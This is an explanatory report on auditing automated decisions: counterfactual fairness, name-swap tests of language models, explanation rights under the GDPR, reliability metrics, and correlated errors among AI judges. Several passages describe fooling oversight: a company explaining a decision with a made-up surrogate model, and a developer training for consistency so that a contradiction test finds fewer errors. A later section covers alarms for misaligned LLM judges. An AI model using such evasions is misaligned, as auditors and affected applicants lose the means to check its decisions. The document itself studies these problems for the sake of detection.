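Whether a decision counts as fair depends on who defines the distance. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to challenge, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. They admit that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a company choosing among three applicants. One has a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, and another has a master's degree and the same experience. Someone has to put a number on the difference between them and decide whether either is closer to the third. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking experts to score a small sample of pairs, which is more practical but cannot guarantee that the inequality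 holds for every pair.

A distance measure can also reproduce past injustice. If one group had worse schools, a distance based on exam results will place its most able members far from the most able members of the other group. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the distance to correct for this, which makes choosing a distance a political decision as well as a technical one.

An auditor without an agreed distance can still test the least controversial case by applying the matched-pair test to one person. An application and a copy with a different name should be at distance zero, so they should have the same chance of approval.

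### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. In symbols, for an applicant with characteristics x who belongs to group a,

P(Ŷ = y if A were a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | x, a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, y is any possible outcome, A is the protected attribute, and a′ is any other group. The equation involves more than changing an entry on a form, because the applicant's other characteristics might have been different too. Working out which ones requires a causal diagram. Kusner and colleagues use a car insurer as an example:

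race → preference for red cars ← aggressive driving → accidents

Suppose drivers of one race like red cars more than other drivers do but are no more aggressive. Aggressive drivers also like red cars, and they have more accidents. The insurer can see the colour of the car but not how aggressive the driver is.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a driver's preference for red equals her aggressiveness, plus 1 if she belongs to group B. A driver from group B has a preference of 3. The calculation has three steps:

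1. Infer what the insurer cannot see. Her aggressiveness must be 2.
2. Change her group from B to A.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. Her preference for red is now 2.

An insurer that sets prices by colour alone fails because it charges her for a 3 but would have charged her for a 2 in the other group. An insurer that subtracts 1 for members of group B passes because it charges her for a 2 either way. Here, an insurer has to use race to be fair. A matched-pair test on names would have passed the first insurer and failed the second, since only the second uses group.

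The standard is very demanding. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, who then default more often because they have no jobs. A lender that predicted every default perfectly would still fail the standard, because some of those people would have repaid had they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues suggest estimating background factors that race does not affect and basing decisions on those. In lending, this could rule out using income, job history and neighbourhood directly. The result also depends on a causal diagram that the available data may not confirm, so two auditors who draw the arrows differently can disagree about whether the same refusal was fair.

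### Whether race or sex can be changed alone

A deeper objection is that the comparison may not make sense. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a standard diagram of the Berkeley admissions case, in which sex affects admission both directly and through the applicant's choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst changes the applicant's sex and holds the department fixed. This assumes modularity, the idea that each arrow in the diagram is a separate mechanism that can be changed without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category, so holding them fixed leaves no separate trait to change.

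In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an analyst who changes the candidate on a résumé from Black to White but keeps the name Jamal and the degree from Howard University. The name and the degree then no longer mean what they did. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that calling an action discrimination evaluates it as well as describing it, and that no counterfactual test can detect discrimination without an account of what the categories are and why the treatment is wrong.

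Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends tests that swap names, which change a signal of race rather than race itself. A rejected candidate is asking how the employer responded to what it could tell about her race, not whether she would have got the job had she lived her whole life as someone of another race, in which case she might never have applied. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves social and moral judgement.

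Mossé and colleagues go further and argue that race can be a cause. If a bird that pecks at anything red is shown a crimson object, it pecks both because the object is crimson and because it is red. They say race, like "red", summarizes more specific features, so changing race means changing some of those features. The analyst has to state which ones, and others can then dispute the list.

These replies support the name swap more convincingly than the insurer's calculation, which still needs a model of how race shapes a person's life. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of causation in a 2020 sex discrimination case, describing a test that changes "one thing at a time". Swapping only the name tests for a penalty on the name, but if the auditor also replaces Howard with another university, the test covers something broader. The objection still means the auditor should list every detail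 that changed and justify treating each as a signal of race.

### Auditing one decision

Suppose a lender used a language model whose answers vary from run to run, and refused an applicant whose name is typical of group B. The auditor can query the model and has a copy of the application.

1. Submit the original application again several times, using the same model version, instructions and settings as the lender.
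2. Change the signal, here the name, and nothing else.
3. Submit the changed version the same number of times, mixing the two versions in random order in case the system changes during the test.
4. Compare the two acceptance rates.

The auditor should set the number of runs in advance and ideally use several names from each group, because a single name may have associations of its own. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, one run of each version is enough.

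In this example, the model accepts the application in 14 of 20 runs under a group A name and in 8 of 20 under the original name. Fisher's exact test applies here. McNemar's test does not, because it needs paired runs, and the third run under one name has no special connection with the third under the other. Fisher's test holds the total at 22 acceptances and calculates how often a random division of the 40 runs into two sets of 20 would put 14 or more acceptances in the first set. This probability is 5.5%, and doubling it to allow for gaps in either direction gives a p-value of 0.11.

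| Runs under each name | Accepted, group A name | Accepted, group B name | Exact p-value | Rough 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 0.11 | About 0 to 54 points |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | Below 0.00000001 | 21 to 39 points |

Twenty runs are therefore too few to tell whether the name affected the decision. An auditor who reported "no significant difference" and stopped would clear a system that may have halved the applicant's chances. If 200 runs produced the same rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference. If the true gap is 30 points, a test with about 50 runs under each name would detect it roughly four times out of five.

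Even the larger test doesn't prove that the name caused this particular refusal. Out of 100 submissions, the model accepts 40 and refuses 60 under the original name, but would accept 70 under the other name. At least 30 of the 60 refusals would therefore have been acceptances under the other name. This means the chance that the name caused this applicant's refusal is at least half, and it could be much higher. I think the auditor's firmer finding is that the name cut her chance of acceptance from 70% to 40%, which an applicant can reasonably object to whatever the result of the single run that counted.

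### An automated version for hiring

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) automates a similar audit. The auditor separates an application's merit features, such as education, from protected attributes and their close proxies. The method then resets the attributes and proxies to the advantaged group's values, scores the application again and flags it if the decision changes. Each decision takes two queries because the audited models always give the same score to the same input.

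Barach trained those models on the Adult and COMPAS data, neither of which concerns hiring. On Adult, a predicted high income stands in for advancing a candidate. The model gave one applicant 28.1 points and rejected her. With the protected features reset, she scored 66.3 and would have advanced. The accompanying explanation, from a simpler model, attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These total 21.5 points, leaving more than 40% of the 38-point shift unexplained.

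The main result on Adult is an AUC of 0.963, meaning that a decision that changed had a larger shift than one that didn't in about 96% of comparisons. Ranking decisions by group membership scored 0.672, and ranking them by closeness to the threshold scored 0.883. However, the same rescoring produces the shift and determines which decisions count as changed, so the result doesn't show that the method finds decisions that anyone had independently judged unfair. An auditor who has rescored every application also already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need to predict them.

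The direction of the changes matters more. Resetting the protected features changed 8.0% of the Adult decisions; 7.1% of all decisions went from acceptance to rejection, and only 0.9% went from rejection to acceptance. Reversing every flagged decision would raise the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449 but cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to 6.6%. Barach recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer rather than correcting them automatically.

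An employer that wants to review large shifts, whether or not they changed a decision, needs a cutoff for "large". Barach reports, without giving figures, that a cutoff tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, and advises using labelled cases to set a separate cutoff for each deployment. Few employers are likely to have cases reliably labelled as fair or unfair.

### The right to an explanation

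Most applicants cannot run such an audit, but European law entitles them to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post, her credit score was in fact good. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

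The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and significantly affect them. The court ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. The blog post presents this as a requirement, which is stronger than the press release's wording. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

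A person may understand an explanation but still be unable to check it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Other people's scores would let her see whether the company had applied the stated rule consistently.

### Checking an explanation from outside

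*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that an outsider who is given only one explanation cannot verify it. For example, a bouncer might turn away guests in disguise only if they are 60 or over, but tell a 62-year-old that he refused her because of her disguise. She is wearing one and he did refuse her, so everything she can check is consistent with his story.

A dishonest company can do the same with software. It makes its decision using a forbidden attribute, builds a second model that ignores the attribute but gives the same answer for this applicant, and then explains the decision using the second model. Such a model always exists, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore the attribute agree with any given decision.

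The bouncer's explanation doesn't hold up if a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and swapped applicants' protected features with those of other applicants. Swapping all four protected features changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only the one that combines sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

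If a fraction r of pairs is incoherent, the chance that none of n pairs is incoherent is (1 − r)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan report that a user would need 160 pairs for all four features and 2,555 for sex and marital status to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair. Those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. For 99%, the formula gives 107 and 1,704. Even these are far more than an ordinary applicant could submit, and a company can block users who send too many queries.

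Pooling explanations works in the bouncer example because many guests wear similar disguises, but it may not work for applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that when applications have many features, each explanation may cover such a small range of cases that an auditor will almost never see two cases in the same range. Decisions and explanations alone are then not enough for an audit, however many people share them.

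Another approach uses cryptography. In *ExpProof* (2025), the company commits to one model in advance, then proves that it computed each explanation correctly from that model, without revealing the model. This would stop the company from inventing a second model for each applicant. The proof would not show that the model is fair, or that the explanation method detects every influence on the decision.

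An explanation that states what would have changed the result can be at least partly tested. If the lender says that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, the applicant or an auditor can resubmit the application with that income and see. Even if the lender is right, a different name might also have led to approval, so the auditor still has to test that too. A regulator that receives the model under the court's ruling can run both tests as often as it needs to, because the company can't limit its queries.

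## Estimating reliability from outputs alone

The auditor who repeatedly submitted the same loan application found that the model accepted it only 40% of the time. Whatever effect the applicant's name had, a model whose answers depend so heavily on chance is unreliable, and repeated queries are enough to show this. It is harder to show that the answers are right, because an auditor often has no correct answers to compare them with. Nobody may know yet who will repay, or checking each answer may take an expert an hour. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the outputs themselves, such as answers that change between runs or differ between models. These signs reveal many errors, but not those that a model makes every time or those that many models share.

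### Measuring each property

Repeatability is the easiest property to measure. The auditor submits each case twice and calculates the share of cases in which the answer changes. If the model accepts an applicant with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for the applicant above and about 4% for someone the model accepts 98% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a related score, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent performs well.

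For outputs on a scale, such as credit scores, a common measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance within cases)

The variance between cases reflects how much their average scores differ, and the variance within cases reflects how much one case's score changes from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a between-case variance of 0.143 and a within-case variance of 0.040 for tasks attempted by Anthropic's Sonnet, which gives an ICC of 0.78. More than a fifth of the variation in scores therefore came from differences between runs of the same task. The ICC also depends on the mix of cases. If the tasks had been more alike, with a between-case variance of only 0.010, the same variation between runs would have produced an ICC of 0.20.

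To measure robustness, the auditor rewords each case without changing its meaning and again counts the changed answers. Some answers would have changed without rewording, so if 4% change when cases are repeated exactly and 10% change when they are reworded, rewording accounts for roughly six percentage points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* instead divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, which can hide changes that cancel out. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the ratio is still a perfect 1.

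To measure calibration, the auditor needs a confidence level for each answer, which they can get by asking the model, and a record of which answers were right. The auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

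The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

Small bins inflate this figure. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers, each with 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by an average of about 11 points through chance alone.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 80% of applicants repay, a model that gives every applicant an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate good borrowers from bad ones. Auditors also measure discrimination, which here means how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They usually use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration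 and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably over that time. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person depends on this separation, so better calibration alone may not help it much.

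Correctness is simply the share of answers that are right. Measuring it takes no statistics, but it does take an answer key.

### Humanity's First Exam

Ordinary benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models succeed on every try. They wrote simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and several variants of each. They kept the tasks that at least three of four people solved and at least one earlier model got wrong. The final test has 136 families of four questions, and they ran each question six times on 18 models.

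Suppose a model answers one question correctly in five of the six runs. Its single-try accuracy on that question is 83%, but the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is only 33%, because five of the 15 possible picks avoid the failure. The strictest score multiplies these chances across the four questions in a family, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

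| Model | Correct on one try | Correct 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% on the strict score. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. The strict score therefore counts both consistent errors and unstable answers, and an auditor who looked only for changing answers would have missed the consistent errors.

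When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong. The comparison with people also favors humans less than the title suggests. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, a lower score than the best models', even after the researchers had removed the questions that most people found hard. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 right in a row. Refusals counted as failures, and without them Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67% instead of 63%.

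### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Instability matters more when an AI agent takes actions, because the user may not be able to undo a failed attempt and try again. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. They ran each task 20 times and checked the company's records afterwards instead of trusting what the agent reported.

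| Model | Success on one try | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 trailed Claude Opus 5 by nine points on a single try and by 30 when every run had to succeed. Qwen completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so an auditor who let it retry until it succeeded would have thought it excellent. Claude did nearly half of the tasks dependably and failed some or all of the time on the rest. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. Some of the variation may not come from the agents, because a language model played the customer and could phrase its replies differently each time.

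The gap isn't always so large. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which has agents carry out long chains of software requests, frontier models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five runs had to pass, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 26.3. Passing all five runs is easier than passing all 20, but the contrast suggests that the best agents can be quite consistent on some kinds of work.

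A more capable agent isn't necessarily more consistent. On the coding tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but in all five runs on only nine, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but its overall score was the most stable from run to run because high and low results on different tasks cancelled out. A stable average might satisfy an employer using a model to assess applicants, but it doesn't mean that each applicant gets a reliable decision.

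A single recorded run also gives a misleading picture of individual tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower when rerun, and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher. The overall average hardly changed, so it didn't show these shifts.

A model can give inconsistent results even when it is set to choose the most probable word each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used that setting wherever the models allowed it and still found inconsistency, which it attributes to causes such as rounding in the hardware and the number of requests a server handles at once. Agents handled failed tools and altered data formats well, but rewording the instructions in ways a person would hardly notice caused more trouble.

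### Uncertainty from repeated sampling

Since unstable answers often mean that a model is guessing, an auditor might use instability to find errors without an answer key. A simple count of different answers would be misleading, because "1974" and "It took effect in 1974" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. The auditor asks a question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

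SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers say that a law took effect in 1974, two say 1976 and one says 1979, the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30. Ten answers of 1974 would give 0, even if the law took effect in 1984. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. A model that learned the wrong date will repeat it.

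That limitation matters a great deal with newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy and several alternatives on seven sets of questions. The table gives the AUC for GPT-5.4, which here is the chance that a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
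|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Long regulatory questions | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On four of the seven sets, semantic entropy performed at about chance level, mainly because models repeated the same wrong answers. Semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer falls into one group. Among the questions that models got wrong, the share where this happened ranged from 39% for the ambiguous questions to 99% for the financial summaries.

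Part of the failure comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose texts were numerically similar, which could easily merge two different sums of money. The "graded similarity" method measures how far apart the same answers are without grouping them. It did much better on cheques and financial summaries, so GPT-5.4's answers must have varied in ways that the grouping missed.

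Token probabilities, which the model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes, did better on most of the question sets, but an auditor can use them only if the interface reveals them. They also miss errors that the model makes confidently. When all the sampled answers fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the questions, had less token uncertainty than a typical right answer. Each set had at most 200 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

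*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer given with confidence and tests 14 detection methods on two models. The methods mostly gave their highest scores to responses such as "I don't know". Users can already see that these responses are uncertain, so flagging them adds little.

Agreement among repeated answers is still some evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computing course had collected, 50 for each question. Accuracy rose with agreement for every model and question set, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often. When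 it reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Current models do far better on such questions, so the 48% is out of date, but a high level of agreement still doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. Auditors therefore need labelled cases to measure how often a given model is right when its answers agree.

### Accuracy without an answer key

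Another approach is to compare several models, or "judges", in the hope that they make different mistakes. Under some strong assumptions, we can infer their accuracy from how often they agree.

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

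Solving for a gives

a = (1 ± √(2A − 1)) / 2

If each pair agrees on 82% of the questions, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and a is either 0.9 or 0.1. An auditor who also assumes that the judges are better than chance can conclude, without knowing any of the correct answers, that each is right 90% of the time.

Two judges would have been enough for that calculation. A third lets the auditor drop the assumption that they are equally accurate. Write b for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. For any two independent judges, 2A − 1 equals the product of their b values, so

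b₁ = √[ (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1) ]

where A₁₂ is the rate of agreement between judges 1 and 2. If the three rates are 86%, 77% and 74%, b₁ is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9, so judge 1 is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for judge 2 and 80% for judge 3.

Everything depends on independence. The chance that two judges are both wrong, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) write it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is

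e₁e₂ + ρ √[ e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂) ]

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take judges who are each right only 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39. They are both wrong on 17% of questions instead of the 9% that independence would produce, and they agree on 74%. An auditor who assumed independence would put that 74% into the formula and conclude that they are right 85% of the time. The more errors they share, the better they look.

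### How many errors models share

A correlation of 0.39 is what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

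effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth fewer than three independent votes. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method, which estimates each judge's error rate from the pattern of votes, recovered little of the lost accuracy because it also assumes independent errors.

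Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of them, but models also share errors on questions with a definite answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84%, compared with 91% for the best single model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, though most of them had little trouble with the other three.

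*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. One explanation is that good models avoid the easy mistakes, so the questions they still miss are those with a tempting wrong answer. Models trained on much the same text could also learn the same falsehoods.

Choosing judges from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models to read whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. This is because two judges who are often wrong will often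 be wrong together even if their errors are independent, so a less accurate judge from another family can cancel the benefit of diversity.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasts are a special case, because an unforeseeable event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. The human figures also come from a different study. Still, the gap is wide enough that the models probably share more errors than people do.

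### What logic alone can establish

An auditor can still draw some conclusions without assuming anything about how the judges' errors are related. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Judges who agree on 82% of questions disagree on 18%, so if they are equally accurate, each must be wrong on at least 9% of all questions. Where they agree, they could always be right or always be wrong. The agreement rate alone is therefore consistent with any accuracy from 9% to 91%, and the 90% figure came almost entirely from the assumptions.

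Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this reasoning to build an alarm. The auditor sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program goes through every possible count of how many questions have each answer as the correct one. If no answer key would let all the judges meet the standard, at least one of them falls short. The alarm can't identify which one, but it never goes off by mistake, provided the questions have right answers.

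The paper's example uses 25 comparisons between chatbots' answers, which GPT-4 and a panel of people each graded as a win for chatbot A, a win for chatbot B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off if both judges must be right more than half the time on each of the three types. The published counts contradict this. If the panel was right every time, GPT-4 was right on 3 of A's 4 wins, 10 of B's 18 wins and all 3 ties, so both judges would meet the standard. An alarm does go off if both judges must be right on at least 85% of the comparisons. That standard allows each judge only three errors, but they disagreed on 9 comparisons, so they made at least 9 errors between them.

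When judges agree completely, the method cannot rule out any possible evaluation of them, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. Current models share many errors, so an alarm that depends on disagreement will often fail to go off when it should.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of the errors that models share. They asked each model separately about two contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, the auditor knows they share an error without doing the arithmetic. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were.

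After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the questions. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test cannot distinguish from correct answers. A developer could reduce contradictions by training a model to be consistent, and the test would then find fewer errors even if the model made just as many.

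### Conformal prediction

With a few labelled cases, conformal prediction can give a much stronger guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, chosen to include the right one at least 90% of the time, for example. It works with any model, however badly calibrated.

The auditor starts with n cases whose right answers are known and gives each one a score for how badly the model did. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. (An auditor who sees only answers can use the share of repeated runs that gave the right one.) For a target error rate α, the threshold q is the kth smallest score, where

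k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled cases and a target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For each new case, the set includes every answer whose score would be no higher than q.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying and a 10% chance of defaulting, the set is just "repay". If the chances are 60% and 40%, the set includes both answers, and the lender should probably ask a person to decide.

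The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right answer. Ties between scores can raise this chance but not lower it.

The argument fails if new cases differ from the labelled ones. A lender's new applicants could differ because of a recession, or because its records show outcomes only for the people it approved. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases the auditor might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 83% and 95%.

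The 90% is also an average over future cases. A set with both "repay" and "default" always contains the correct outcome. If 40% of applicants get such a set and the other 60% get a single answer, all the errors fall in the second group, where about one in six answers is wrong. A lender that treated each single-answer set as 90% certain would be overconfident.

The system can also work badly for one group while meeting the guarantee on average. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the error rate is 8% in group A and 28% in group B, the overall rate is 10%, so the guarantee holds even though more than a quarter of group B get a set that leaves out the right answer. The auditor can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each group, but that requires enough labelled cases from each. With a 10% target and fewer than nine cases from group B, k is larger than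 the number of scores, so the only set that meets the guarantee is the one that includes every possible answer.

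## How reliability and fairness come apart

A system can approve two groups at equal rates in every run and still give reliable answers to only one of them. Suppose an auditor submits the same 200 loan applications, 100 from each group, to a model twice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved on the first run | 40 | 40 |
| Approved on the second run | 40 | 40 |
| Approved on both runs | 40 | 20 |
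| Got a different answer each time | 0 | 40 |

The impact ratio is 1 on both runs. But in group B, 20 of the 40 people approved on the first run were refused on the second, and 20 others who had been refused were approved. The auditor would expect this if the model always refused 20 members of group B and approved each of the other 80 with a probability of one half. The selection rates don't show that only group B's decisions depend on chance.

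When the same application gets two different answers, at least one of them is wrong, just as when two judges disagree about a case. In group B, 40 people got both answers, so at least 40 of the 200 decisions about that group were wrong, while the decisions about group A could all be right. An auditor can detect this difference by running every application twice and reporting the share of changed decisions for each group.

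### Bias and noise in CV screening

Instability can also hide a bias. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured instability and bias in four models that screen CVs. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are general-purpose language models. JEV and Laya are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Each model compared 572 real CVs from 11 occupations with one job description per occupation, answering seven questions about each candidate's skills, experience and so on. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and the five highest-scoring candidates in each occupation formed its shortlist.

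The researchers first scored the unchanged CVs seven times. They then added one line to the top of each CV, either a statement such as "Gender: Female" or a name typical of a group, and counted how many candidates dropped off the shortlist.

| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score across runs | Shortlist changes on a rerun | Dropped out after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0 points | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |
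| JEV | 0.5 points | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
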